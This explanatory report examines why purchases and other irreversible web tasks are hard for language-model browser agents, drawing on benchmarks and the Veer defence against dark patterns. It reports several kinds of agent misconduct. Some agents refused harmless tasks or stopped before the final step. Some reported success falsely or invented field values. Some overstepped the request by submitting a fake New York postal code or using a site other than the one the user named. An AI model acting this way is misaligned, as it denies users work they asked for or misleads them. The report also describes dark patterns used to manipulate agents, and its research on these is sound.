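# Why purchases and other irreversible web tasks are hard for language-model agents

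## What a purchase on a website asks of an agent

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model operates software on a person's behalf. On the web, it clicks, scrolls and types in an ordinary browser. People use such agents to collect information from many sites, test software before release, fill in forms and, increasingly, shop. A shopping task ends with an action, usually pressing a "Place order" button, that spends money and starts a delivery. Wu and Marshall (2025) tested several agents on close to 500 live websites and reported in *The Current State of Browser Agents* that agents do noticeably worse at tasks that change something on a website than at tasks that only find information.

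### The loop

Most web agents run the same loop. The program gives the model a view of the current page, the model picks the next action toward the goal, and the browser carries it out. The program then gives the model a view of the updated page. Each round of observing, choosing and acting is a step, and the full sequence of observations and actions on one task is a trajectory. Wu and Marshall, who founded Halluminate, a company that builds training environments for these agents, give the example of buying a power tool. The agent looks at a manufacturer's storefront, reasons that it needs the search bar, and clicks there. Because the agent follows no fixed script, it can cope with a shop it has never visited, and each choice depends on what it can see at that moment.

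An agent can take in a web page as a screenshot or as text. A vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) interprets the screenshot. The agent's program extracts the text from the page's HTML, the code that the site sends to the browser, or from the document object model (DOM), the browser's live tree of everything on the page. Some agents use both forms because each leaves things out. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) explains that page structure can expose meaning that the pixels hide, while a screenshot keeps visual relationships that a text version loses. On a product page, for example, the text may show which size option has the "selected" attribute when the screenshot shows only a slightly thicker border, but the screenshot makes it obvious which of two prices is next to which size.

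*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) describes the web as only partly observable because the agent sees the current page but has no direct access to the records on the server. For example, a cart icon with a small "1" on it shows that the cart holds an item, but the agent has to open the cart to learn which item it is.

An agent usually has to go through checkout one click at a time. Many sites offer application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other programs send them structured requests. But according to Jiang, Xi and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, public APIs usually cover search and lookup, while the steps that finish a task stay on the interactive pages. A travel site may provide flight and price data through its API but handle seats, bags and refunds only on its website. A change of shipping address may depend on a cart that exists only in the current browser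 session. Jiang and colleagues estimate that an ordinary checkout or travel booking takes tens of interactions.

### One kettle, twenty steps

Suppose a user gives an agent this errand: buy one 1.7-litre kettle, for at most $60 delivered, by Friday, to the office, with nothing else in the order. It is Tuesday, and the user is already signed in at a large online shop that also hosts outside sellers. A trajectory that gets everything right might run like this:

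1. Type "1.7 litre kettle" into the search box.
2. Press Enter.
3. Scroll through the results.
4. Open the page of a kettle that looks suitable.
5. Select the 1.7-litre version, because the page opened on the 1.0-litre one.
6. Open the list of sellers.
7. Choose the shop itself, at $49, over an outside seller who asks $43 but cannot deliver before next week.
8. Change the quantity from 2 to 1, because the page opened on a two-for-less offer.
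9. Press "Add to cart".
10. Decline the $5 protection plan that pops up.
11. Open the cart.
12. Remove a phone cable that the user left there last week.
13. Press "Proceed to checkout".
14. Open the list of saved addresses, because checkout has filled in the user's home.
15. Select the office.
16. Choose express delivery, $6 and due on Thursday, over free delivery, due next Monday.
17. Select the card that the user wants to pay with.
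18. Scroll down to the order summary and read it: one kettle at $49, delivery at $6, tax at $4.40, total $59.40.
19. Press "Place order".
20. Read the confirmation page and note the order number.

No single step here is difficult. Much of the work is correcting the shop's defaults. An agent that accepted them all would finish sooner, but it would buy two one-litre kettles and a phone cable, for delivery to the user's home the following week.

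At step 19, eight things have to be right at once.

| Part of the state | Right for this order | Wrong value that the agent meets on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Variant | 1.7 litres | 1.0 litre |
| Quantity | One | Two |
| Seller | The shop, which can deliver in time | The cheaper outside seller |
| Delivery option | Express, due Thursday | Free, due next Monday |
| Address | The office | The user's home |
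| Extras | None | The protection plan, the phone cable |
| Payment card | The one the user wants to use | Another card saved in the account |
| Total | At most $60, with delivery and tax | Over $60 once the plan is in the order |

The user's request settles six of these entries outright. It does not name a seller or a card, so the agent has to work out the seller from the deadline and the price, and know or ask which card to use. The entries depend on one another. The seller determines the delivery options, the address can change both the delivery date and the tax, and nearly every other entry can affect the total. With 60 cents to spare, the agent cannot be sure of the total until it has settled the other entries.

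### State, tasks and the commit

All eight entries are part of the web state, the conditions that determine what an action does. The button at step 19 looks the same whether the cart holds one kettle or two.

Dihan and colleagues divide this state into temporary and persistent state. Temporary state covers the elements on the page, the scroll position and the open tabs. Persistent state covers the data on the site's server, along with cookies and local storage, which the site keeps in the user's browser. Reloading the page is a quick way to tell them apart, since persistent state survives it. Scrolling through search results changes only temporary state. On many shops, so does choosing a size, which may return to 1.0 litre after a reload. Clicking "Add to cart" changes persistent state, and the kettle will still be in the cart tomorrow. The phone cable that was there before the agent started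 is also persistent state.

The type of request a browser sends is a rough sign of whether an action changes anything on the server. A browser normally sends a GET request to fetch something and a POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE request to change something. WebOperator, the agent that Dihan and colleagues built, uses these requests to judge, after a click, whether the click altered anything lasting. They call an action "safe" if it affects only temporary state and "destructive" if it modifies persistent state. "Destructive" actions therefore include "Add to cart", which the agent can reverse with one more click, as well as "Place order". The request type will not usually distinguish the two, since a shop would normally handle both as POST.

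Wu and Marshall make a similar distinction between whole tasks. A read task only gathers information, while a write task creates or changes something on the site, such as a submitted application or a new comment. A purchase is a write task because it changes persistent state. "Which 1.7-litre kettle could reach the office by Friday for $60?" is a read task, and telling the agent to buy the kettle makes it a write task. An agent would begin both with much the same steps, searching, scrolling, opening a page and comparing sellers.

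Most of the changes in a write task are provisional. The commit is the action that makes the result binding, and in the kettle errand it is step 19. Until then, the agent can empty the cart or switch the address with a few clicks. Afterwards, the shop has an order and the card has been charged, and how much the buyer can undo depends on the shop and on how quickly somebody notices. A commit also affects people outside the browser. During Halluminate's tests, Wu and Marshall received notifications that agents had booked tables at real restaurants on their behalf, and they had to cancel the reservations.

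### Agents that can now buy things

Two large companies offer agents with this ability to consumers. In September 2026, OpenAI launched its Dots, assistants inside ChatGPT that can browse, send email and make purchases. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI first offered them on the $100-a-month Pro plan, then opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December.

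A Dot pays through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced on 13 November for Pro subscribers in the United States and has since opened to American subscribers on the cheaper plan, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. The wallet replaces the card details with a payment token. Before any money moves, the user reviews the items and the total, picks the card, and approves the purchase with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, adds that OpenAI wants agents to gradually have more control. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week, but that figure covers all ChatGPT users, not only those who have shopped with a Dot.

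Muse, Meta's rival agent, became available in the United States and Canada on 8 September 2026. On 21 October Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people there had set one up and that a quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. By 9 November more than 11 million people had set up Muse, according to Ingham (2026) in *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*. Not everyone who sets up an agent uses it regularly. A few weeks after the launch, a little over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week, according to internal Meta data described in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*.

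In the United Kingdom, where Meta launched Muse in November, the agent can keep comparing products after the user closes the app. At checkout, however, the user must approve each purchase separately, even after connecting the store and saving a payment method (GeekRadar, *Meta launches Muse in the UK*, 2026).

Steele notes that some retailers and service providers ban AI agents from their platforms. Osmonbekov reports that Meta is working with partners including Shopify and Walmart on a standard that would let a consumer's agent deal directly with a business's agent, and that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects the market to move away from agents that navigate every site like a human. Li also expects businesses to adopt this approach unevenly, so agents will still have to navigate many shops' sites themselves.

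### The argument in four premises

Buying something is harder for an agent than looking something up, even though the agent sees the same kind of page and makes the same kind of click. One explanation rests on four premises.

1. A purchase is right only if every relevant part of the state is right at the commit. A kettle of the right size, from the right seller, at the right price, is still a failed errand if it goes to the wrong address.
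2. Agents make mistakes and often miss them. Dong and colleagues keep these two things apart when they classify failed runs. Clicking the wrong control is a failure of execution. Stopping too early, skipping or botching a check, and repeating an action that has no effect are failures of verification and feedback.
3. The commit can be neither rehearsed nor fully undone. An ordinary shop has no practice mode in which "Place order" shows what would happen and then puts everything back. A return or a refund offsets the order without erasing it.
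4. No later or outside check reliably catches what the agent missed. The candidates include the user who approves the purchase, a second model that reviews the agent's work, the shop's own form validation and the confirmation page.

At the same skill per step, an agent does worse on purchases than on look-ups. If it gets each of the eight entries right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, all eight will be right in about 85% of orders (0.98 to the eighth power). Roughly one order in seven will therefore contain an error when the agent reaches the buy button.

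An agent looking up a kettle can open the wrong page, go back and open another without affecting its answer. If it makes mistakes at the same rate when buying one, any mistake that changes the site's state remains until something corrects it. The agent often won't correct it (second premise). It can't place a trial order to discover the mistake, or undo the mistake after a real order (third premise). Nobody else dependably steps in (fourth premise).

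The argument needs the fourth premise as much as the others. If a user glancing at the order summary always noticed the wrong address and corrected it, the kettle would arrive at the office even if the agent kept making that mistake.

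## How buying differs from looking something up

Suppose the user asks the agent what the same shop charges for a 1.7-litre kettle, instead of asking it to buy one. The right answer is $49. Finding the price takes the same first steps as buying the kettle, but the consequences of a mistake are different.

### The price of the kettle and the kettle

Looking up a product doesn't change anything in the shop. If the agent opens the wrong page, the user will at most see some adverts for that product. But a mistake while making a purchase can leave an unwanted protection plan in the cart.

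The agent can also repeat a look-up as often as needed. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWebRL*, trained a small web agent and tested it on three benchmarks made up mostly of look-ups. It solved an average of 68% of tasks with one attempt, and over 90% when given four attempts and credited if any of them succeeded. Someone still has to pick the right answer from the four. The extra look-ups do no harm, but trying to buy the kettle four times could mean paying for four kettles.

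The order of steps matters more in a purchase than in a lookup. An agent looking up a product can find the price and the seller in either order. When it buys the product, it has to set the address before the delivery option and settle everything before it presses "Place order". Removing an unwanted phone cable from the cart, for example, changes the purchase only if the agent does it before placing the order.

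The user can check the $49 before acting on it, by opening the page or asking the agent to look again. A purchase is different because the user can't check the order until the agent has placed it. The summary at step 18 is a useful preview, but it only helps if the agent reads it correctly before placing the order.

A wrong purchase doesn't always do more harm than a wrong answer, so harm is the least dependable difference between buying and looking something up. A user who is told a price is $43 instead of $49 has lost nothing yet, while a user who receives a one-litre kettle by mistake has to send it back and has no kettle on Friday. But people also act on what they look up, and a wrong visa deadline can ruin a holiday, while most shops will take back a kettle.

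### Tasks that fall in between

Some tasks resemble purchases but are closer to look-ups. For example, an agent can filter a page of kettles by typing a price range into two boxes, ticking "1.7 litres" and pressing "Apply". This takes much the same skill as filling in an address, but it only changes which kettles the page shows.

A look-up behind a login has side effects. To find out when the user last bought a kettle, the agent has to sign in, which changes persistent state, may send a code to the user's phone and may lock the account after a few wrong passwords. Once the agent is in, though, it can read the order history as many times as it needs to.

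The shop shows the delivered price, $59.40, only at step 18, after the agent has filled the cart, removed the cable, changed the address and chosen express delivery. An agent asked only for the total has to go through most of the steps of a purchase and then put the cart and the address back as they were.

Even asking for a price can be irreversible. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks on live websites, asked agents to get car insurance quotes from at least three companies. An agent running the model Qwen 3.5 worked through about forty screens and then submitted the user's contact details, car and driving history. Once an insurer has received this information, nobody can take it back. The site served only the United States and rejected the Toronto user's postal code, so the agent typed in a New York one. The run counted as a success, although quotes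 for a New York address are of little use to a driver in Toronto.

It therefore makes more sense to classify actions than whole tasks. The WebOperator agent does this by the type of request the browser sends, but that is only a rough guide. Zhang and colleagues examined 177,687 requests of the types that normally change something, excluding the final submissions. Third-party advertising and tracking accounted for 57.1%. Another 41.5% were network checks and data queries that sites sent in the same format. Only 0.2% updated a cart or a session.

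### Web Bench

Wu and Marshall's finding comes from tests on Web Bench, a set of 5,750 tasks on 452 popular websites. Their company, Halluminate, built it with Skyvern, which makes its own web agent. In Skyvern's *Web Bench*, published in May 2025, every agent did much worse on write tasks than on read tasks. Each agent had up to 50 steps per task, and people checked the results. Anthropic's agent did best at reading and Skyvern's did best at writing, so a vendor came first in a category it had helped define. The gap between reading and writing is harder to attribute to self-interest, since Skyvern's own agent showed it too.

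A bigger problem is that Skyvern's write tasks include logging in, entering two-factor codes and downloading files. Downloading an invoice changes nothing on the server, so it is a read task by the definition used here. Logging in does change something, but a failed login may only mean that the site detected a bot. Some of the gap between read and write tasks therefore comes from difficulty getting into sites.

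The agents also failed in different ways on the two kinds of task. On read tasks, they mostly got lost on the site or extracted the wrong information. On write tasks, they mostly could not operate a control, such as the button that closes a pop-up, or reported success when they had not finished. For example, an agent would press "Submit" and assume the form had gone through when the site had instead shown a CAPTCHA.

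### ClawBench

ClawBench, from April 2026, has 153 tasks on 144 live sites, and every task requires the agent to submit something, such as a purchase, booking, job application or review. Zhang and colleagues collected the tasks from people who use the sites, and left out any that required a phone code or an identity check, or that had more than one irreversible step.

ClawBench lets agents shop on real sites without buying anything by blocking a single request. A person first completes the task, and the researchers record the address, type and required fields of the request that would make the result binding. When an agent later sends a matching request, software attached to the browser copies the contents and stops the request before it reaches the site. The searches, carts and forms before that request are all real. In the 153 human runs, the software caught the final request every time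 and never blocked ordinary navigation. In the kettle errand, the agent would press "Place order" at step 19, but the order would not go through and no confirmation page would appear, so ClawBench cannot test step 20.

Each agent acts for an invented user called Alex Green and has Alex's address, email account, CV and a payment card that does not work. Under its instructions, it has full permission to act and must not ask for confirmation. It has 30 minutes per task, while the person who did the same tasks typically needed about four and a half.

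A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then judges each run using the task, records of what the agent and the person did, and the contents of the blocked request if there was one. The agent may take a different route from the person, but it has to submit equivalent values.

All eight models ran inside the same agent program, OpenClaw.

| Model | Tasks passed, of 153 | Shopping tasks passed, of 16 | Median browser calls per run |
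|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 10 | 61 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | – | 37 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 5 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | 3 | 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 1 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | – | 39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 0 | 16 |

All eight models failed the same 68 tasks, and there was no task that all eight passed. The best model did nearly twice as well at shopping as overall, but it failed all eight job-search tasks. "Write tasks" is evidently a broad category, and buying from shops may be one of its easier parts.

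Human reviewers checked the judge's verdicts on all 153 runs from each of two models. They agreed with the judge on 93.46% of Sonnet 4.6's runs and 84.97% of GPT-5.4's. The Sonnet 4.6 results are reassuring, because the judge passed 51 runs, the reviewers passed 53, and 47 of those were the same. For GPT-5.4, the judge passed 10 runs and the reviewers passed 13, but they had none in common. They agreed only on failures, which is easy when most runs fail. GPT-5.4's score is low by either verdict, but it doesn't show which tasks the model can do.

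A pass also does not always mean that the agent sent the final request. Across all eight models, the judge passed 215 runs, but the blocking software caught a final request in only 111, so at least 104 passes came from runs in which it caught nothing. The rules allow this in some cases, such as when the site demands a phone verification that the agent cannot complete, or when the shop declines the dud card.

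### What stopped the agents

Zhang and colleagues read 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failed runs and tagged each with one or more causes. Anti-bot defences blocked the agent in eight runs. In seven it stopped before the final submission, and in five it got stuck signing in or signing up. It chose the wrong version of a product in four, got caught in loops on pages that kept changing in three, and made up a value for a field in two.

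Scores like these count several kinds of failure together, and some of them don't show that the agent can't shop. The site may block the agent, or the agent may refuse the task, or it may fill in everything correctly but not press the final button.

Blocked access is clearly a large part of the difficulty. Yang and colleagues inspected 100 failed runs by their own agent on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live sites. Problems with access and the environment, such as pages that would not load and checks that the visitor was human, accounted for 51 failures. Another 27 came from faulty reasoning or missing knowledge, and 13 from misreading the page or clicking the wrong thing. The other nine came from an unclear task or a mistaken judge. The agent used a small model, and the researchers ran it without the commercial browser service they used for their official scores. That service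 makes blocking less common, so a stronger agent with better access would have a different mix of failures.

If the 26 runs are typical of Sonnet 4.6's 102 failures on ClawBench, leaving out the runs that hit a bot wall would raise its score from 33% to roughly 42%. Also leaving out the sign-in failures would raise it to about 50%, but that is probably too generous, because some of those agents seem to have had a way forward. On the grocery site Instacart, for example, one entered an email address to log in and then stopped.

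Blocking also affects look-ups, so it can explain the gap between reading and writing only if it affects write tasks more, which it probably does. A shop will show its prices to almost anyone, but it may require an account, an emailed code or billing details before it takes an order. ClawBench reports such demands at the last step on several sites, even after tasks known to need a phone code were excluded. A person shopping from an account with a saved card would face fewer of these demands than an agent with a fresh browser and no history.

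Some runs failed before any shopping began. GPT-5.4 ended 85 of its 153 runs itself, and in at least half of its runs the recording contains no request to any website. Zhang and colleagues mention that agents refused harmless tasks with real consequences because of their safety policies. Such refusals may account for some of GPT-5.4's exits, but they don't count them separately. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite sat idle until it timed out in 131 runs, and GLM-5 timed out in 69.

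Stopping before the last button is harder to classify. In six of the eight models, many failures ended at the final confirmation step, a pattern Zhang and colleagues call "last-mile hesitation". In a product such as Muse or ChatGPT Wallet, where the user approves each purchase, an agent that fills in everything and stops there has done its job. ClawBench counts this as a failure because the agent had instructions to go ahead, which is reasonable for a test of following instructions.

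An agent may also stop early for reasons other than hesitation. In the case that Zhang and colleagues present in most detail, Sonnet 4.6 was buying a cleanser and a serum from a cosmetics shop. It put both in the cart, went to checkout and entered the name and email address. The record ends in the middle of the street address, after "664 Spadin". Nothing in the record suggests that the agent had doubts about buying, and it looks more like the run broke off.

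Other agents continued on the wrong site. GLM-5 was supposed to apply for a flat on the property site Zillow, but when it met a test for human visitors, it moved to a different rental site and didn't apply for anything there. In other runs, agents used DoorDash instead of Uber Eats. A second site is often a sensible fallback for a look-up, but an application to a different landlord is not the one the user requested.

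Failed runs were also longer. Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 64 browser calls when it succeeded and 120 when it failed, so giving it more steps would not have made many of the failed runs succeed.

### When the score is wrong

To check the scoring of five benchmarks, Dong and colleagues had two language models and two groups of people review 150 runs that the benchmarks had marked as failures. Benchmark errors accounted for 15.3% of these recorded failures (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task but the automatic check had rejected it, and in 4.7% the task was impossible, for example because a search engine had shut down. They reviewed only recorded failures, so they did not measure how many recorded successes were wrong.

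WebArena, which often compares an agent's answer with a stored one, graded five of 23 runs incorrectly. WorkArena, which checks the records and fields that the agent was supposed to change, graded all 24 correctly. The samples are small, but the difference makes sense. A correct answer can be worded in many ways, so it is harder to check than the value in a database field. Write tasks are therefore easier to grade, at least for a researcher who has access to the database.

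ClawBench's researchers have no access to the databases of 144 companies, and some of their verdicts look doubtful. One task was to order a Big Mac and "one 20 pc McNuggets" through DoorDash. Sonnet 4.6 put a 20-piece box in the cart, but the judge marked it as the wrong item because the person whose order was used for comparison had bought two boxes of ten. The agent's choice fits the instruction better than the person's. The run failed anyway, because its final request lacked the cart number. The judge also passed a run on the Make-A-Wish charity's site in which the agent had invented a phone number.

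Such errors don't explain the low overall scores, since human reviewers raised Sonnet 4.6's result by only 1.3 percentage points. After Dong and colleagues removed the wrong and unclear verdicts, 122 real failures remained. Of these, 39.3% were failures to check or respond to what had happened, 35.2% were bad planning, and only 13.9% were failures to carry out a sound plan, such as clicking the wrong control. The most common single fault, at 29.5%, was repeating an action that had no effect.

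### Checkout with nothing in the way

If submitting things were hard in itself, agents should struggle at checkout even on a site that doesn't try to block them. *WebMall* (Peeters, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) provides a test of this, with four self-hosted online shops, 4,421 real product offers and 91 tasks. In some tasks, the agent only has to find products. In others, it is given a product and has to add it to the cart, or go on to check out with shipping and billing details.

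GPT-5.4, which passed 6.5% of ClawBench, completed all the cart and checkout tasks in each of the three set-ups that included the accessibility tree, a structured text version of the page originally meant for screen readers. With screenshots alone, it completed 79%. Searching was harder. At best, the model completed 69% of the searches for a specific product, 64% of those with vague requirements and 63% of those for the cheapest offer. It completed 75% of the tasks that required finding an offer and then buying it.

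When a model from early 2026 had the right product and access to the site, it never failed to fill in the checkout form. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that write tasks are inherently harder. The model's failures in the combined tasks probably came from choosing the wrong offer.

The comparison favours checkout in two ways. In most of the searches, the agent had to return every matching offer from four shops and no others, so a single omission counted as failure. The checkout score depends on which products the agent bought, so an order for the right kettle would count even if it went to the wrong address.

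WebMall is still consistent with a narrower claim. Filling in the form is easy, but a purchase is hard because the agent has to look something up, which can go wrong in many ways, and then acts on the result before anyone has checked it. The other entries in the order also have to be right. The reasoning failures that Yang and colleagues report are consistent with this explanation. Their agent often met most of the requirements for a product, such as price, colour and rating, but overlooked one.

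### How far agents have come since

The ClawBench results in the table come from models that are now well behind the best. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it could fill in forms and move through web pages "often at superhuman speed" (Fortune, 2026). In OpenAI's tests, it finished tasks on the Mind2Web benchmark 1.9 times faster than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because of changes to the surrounding software. OpenAI also reported a rise from 65.7% to 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of long computer tasks.

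Anthropic's models improved quickly over the same months. Browser Use, a company that makes software for web agents, reported in *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* that Claude Fable 5 completed 80% of 100 live web tasks in June, 12 points ahead of GPT-5.5. The run cost $581, or nearly $6 a task. By September its successor, Fable 5.1, completed 82% of the hardest browser test run by another company, Browserbase, up from 57% for Fable 5, according to Tabbit's (2026) summary of Anthropic's release. These tests mix looking things up with filling in forms, so they show that web agents in general have improved a great deal, but not how much better they have become at making purchases.

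Agents score close to the top of the scale on look-ups. In 2025, OpenAI's Operator scored 61.3% on Online-Mind2Web under human judging, while other agents scored near 30%, according to Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents*. A later table by Browser Use gives 93% for GPT-5.4 and 97% for Browser Use's own agent. The true rise is probably smaller, because scores also depend on the judge and the software around the model. One agent scored 78.7% with human judges and 64.7% with an automatic one, according to Steel.dev, a vendor that collects published results. GPT-5 scored 42.33% in one independent set-up, recorded in Princeton HAL's *SeeAct*, and 57.7% in another that Yang and colleagues cite. Princeton HAL's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard could have settled such differences, but it has stopped adding new models.

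Agents score much lower on long tasks that change things than on lookups, though their scores are rising. On AutomationBench, which simulates office work across several applications, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, up from 18.1% for its predecessor, according to MindStudio. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%, up from 17.1%, according to Fame Systems. By comparison, Fable 5 scored 88.0% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, according to a copy of Anthropic's results kept by JC AI Wiki. These scores suggest that the gap between looking things up and changing things was still wide in the autumn of 2026, at least for work that involves many steps and several programs. The difference between the scores doesn't measure that gap, because the tests also differ in difficulty. Both companies have since released newer versions, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

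ClawBench now has a second set of 130 tasks on 63 sites. In May 2026, NAIL Group, which built the benchmark, still gave 33.3% as the top score to date. At that time, TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* leaderboard had one entry for the new set, a model listed as Owl Alpha. The leaderboard separately measures whether the agent sent the right kind of final request and whether its contents were correct, which the original score combined. Owl Alpha got past the sites' bot defenses and sent the final request in 63 of the 130 tasks, but the judge accepted the contents of only 24. Without the software that blocked the requests, the 39 that the judge rejected would have reached the sites too.

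## Page and account state that changes what a click does

Clicking "Place order" buys whatever the order contains at that moment. The contents depend on what the agent has done, what the user left in the account, what the shop filled in, and what has changed since the agent last looked.

Each row below is a version of the kettle errand in which the agent has done everything else right.

| State before the click | Click | Result |
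|---|---|---|
| Last week's phone cable is still in the cart | "Proceed to checkout" | The cable goes into the order |
| The account's default address is the user's home | "Place order" | The kettle goes to the wrong building |
| The shop has already ticked the box for a protection plan | "Add to cart" | The cart holds a kettle and a $5 plan |
| The login session has expired | "Proceed to checkout" | A sign-in page opens instead |
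| The kettle has gone up by $1 since the agent chose it | "Place order" | The total is over $60 |

### Hidden, elsewhere or changing

Some state is stored on the shop's server and not shown on any page. For example, a shop might allow one discounted kettle per customer, or hold orders to an address the account has never used. The agent learns about such a rule only from an error message or, worse, from an order that never ships.

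Other state is visible, but on a different page. The agent can see the phone cable by opening the cart, and the saved addresses are one click away from checkout. The difficulty is knowing to look. The agent also has to remember what it saw, because it looked at the cart at step 11 and places the order at step 19.

Prices, stock, delivery cut-offs and login sessions can change while the agent is working. This affects slow agents more, because an item has more time to sell out before they order.

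An agent can open the cart to check its contents and reread the total just before ordering, although the price could still change a second later. It can do very little about a rule that no page shows, except read the shop's response carefully.

### A right click with an unauthorized result

An action can be right for the task and still do something the user never authorized, as Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026) point out in *Before Acting, Change the State*. In their example, the user wants to buy a product, and the shop has added a warranty to the checkout. Going to checkout is the correct next step, so a second program that checks each action before the agent carries it out will approve this one if it evaluates only the step, and the user will pay for the warranty. If the program detects the warranty and blocks the step, the user will not get the product either.

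Veer, a program that sits between the agent and the browser, changes the state first and then lets the click go ahead. It can do only what the agent can do, such as reading pages and clicking, and has no access to the shop's server.

Suppose the kettle shop puts its protection plan straight into the cart instead of offering it in a pop-up. The order summary lists a kettle at $49, the plan at $5, delivery at $6 and tax at $4.40, for a total of $64.40. The agent overlooks the plan and is about to press "Place order". Veer would handle this as follows.

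1. **Assess the consequence.** At the start, Veer lists what the user has authorized, and every entry has to quote the user's own words. Nothing on the website can add to this list, so a banner recommending the plan makes no difference. Veer then combines the current page with facts it has kept from earlier pages and predicts what the click will commit the user to, in this case a kettle and a protection plan for $64.40. It compares the prediction with the list and finds that the plan is unauthorized. If it couldn't tell, it would look for more evidence, and it would hold the click if it still couldn't tell.
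2. **Plan a change of state.** Veer writes down the state that causes the problem (the plan in the cart), the state it wants (a cart without the plan) and the state it must keep (one 1.7-litre kettle, the office address, express delivery and the right card). It then lists all the corrective actions, such as opening the cart and removing the plan, with the expected result of each and any earlier action on which it depends. It finishes the list before it clicks anything, because trying out ideas on the live cart would change the cart.
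3. **Make each change and verify it.** Before each action, Veer finds the control again on the live page. Afterwards it compares the page with the expected result. If "Remove" has taken out the kettle instead of the plan, Veer drops the remaining actions and makes a new list for the same goal. At the end it checks that the plan has gone and that everything it had to keep is still there. Going back to the cart could, for instance, have reset the delivery address to the user's home.

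The agent then takes over again and buys the kettle for $59.40.

Veer works only when the request is specific enough to check against. The plan is an easy case because the user gave a price limit and asked for nothing else in the order. The user named no seller, so Veer would have much less to check against if the agent chose a bad one.

### With and without Veer

Yang, Cheng and Xie tested Veer on two benchmarks of dark patterns, which are designs that steer people towards choices they might not otherwise make. They report that earlier studies found agents highly susceptible to them. In TrickyArena, six agents fell for an average of 41% of the individual dark patterns, and in DECEPTICON, another benchmark, more than 70% of tasks ended in an undesirable outcome.

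TrickyArena has shopping, news, music and health sites. The researchers used 88 runs with one dark pattern each and 68 with two to four at once. WebDecept repeats 45 shopping tasks under each of seven kinds of deception, for 315 runs. In the main tests, both the agent and Veer ran on GPT-5.6-Luna.

| Benchmark | Defence | Task completed | Deceptive outcome | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
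| TrickyArena, one dark pattern | None | 80.7% | 29.5% | 60.2% |
| | Veer | 86.4% | 4.5% | 85.2% |
| TrickyArena, several | None | 66.2% | 54.4% | 38.2% |
| | Veer | 72.1% | 14.7% | 67.6% |
| WebDecept, all 315 runs | None | 47.6% | 37.5% | 28.6% |
| | Veer | 41.0% | 0.3% | 41.0% |
| WebDecept, 225 runs with a safe way to finish | None | 50.2% | 17.8% | 40.0% |
| | Veer | 57.3% | 0.0% | 57.3% |

A run counts as safely completed if the agent finished the task and no deceptive outcome occurred. With Veer, the agent completed nearly all of its finished tasks safely. Without Veer, 60 of the 150 tasks that the agent completed on WebDecept included something the user hadn't asked for.

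Veer completed fewer WebDecept tasks overall because two of the seven scenarios specify no safe way to finish. In one, a fake link replaces the intended path, and in the other, the price in the cart changes before the purchase. The unprotected agent finished 37 of the 90 runs of these scenarios, all with a deceptive outcome, while Veer finished none. Stopping is clearly right if the new price is over the user's limit. But if the user set no limit and the price rose by a dollar, many people would still want the item, so WebDecept's scoring is stricter than some buyers would want.

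The totals don't show how much the results varied by scenario. The unprotected agent usually ignored sales talk but often missed changes to its order. Pop-ups and banners meant to persuade it worked in only 3 of 180 runs. But when the shop slipped a donation into the cart, the agent paid for it in 37 of 45 runs, and when the price in the cart changed, the trick succeeded in 39 of 45.

The model could recognize the donation, since Veer used the same model and let none of the 45 donations through. A standing warning about deceptive designs in the agent's instructions cut the number of donations let through from 37 to 10, but it reduced price-change failures only from 39 to 35. Much of the problem therefore seems to be that the agent goes on to the next step without working out what its order contains. Veer's check caught every donation, which counts against the fourth premise of the argument,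 that no outside check reliably catches what the agent missed, at least for extras that are visible on a page.

Changing the state worked much better than blocking bad clicks. Safe completion on the 88 TrickyArena runs fell from 85.2% with the full version of Veer to 50.0% with a version that only rejected bad clicks, which is lower than with no defence. A version that could make only one correction before handing back control reached 61.4%. Some corrections need several steps in the right order, such as turning off two settings and then saving them. Removing Veer's notes from earlier pages lowered safe completion by about eight percentage points.

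TrickyArena is weaker evidence about shopping than its totals suggest. In the single-pattern runs without a defence, only eight of the 26 deceptive outcomes were on the shopping site, and four of those involved cookies. The agent accepted an unwanted warranty in just one of five runs. Veer had an advantage because it could take up to eight browser actions of its own on top of the agent's normal allowance. Still, it raised safe completion by 4.8 to 29.4 percentage points in all 12 combinations of agent, model and benchmark tested.

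Veer can't help with state that leaves no trace on any page. Even with Veer, the agent failed to complete 96 of 225 tasks where WebDecept offered a safe way to finish.

### Pages that change or break

An honest shop can also respond to a click in a way the agent doesn't expect. For *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ten working websites, wrote 149 tasks for them, and then disrupted the sites in six ways. Scripts checked whether the agent reached certain points in each task, such as opening the right page or filling in a form correctly. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with up to 100 steps per task.

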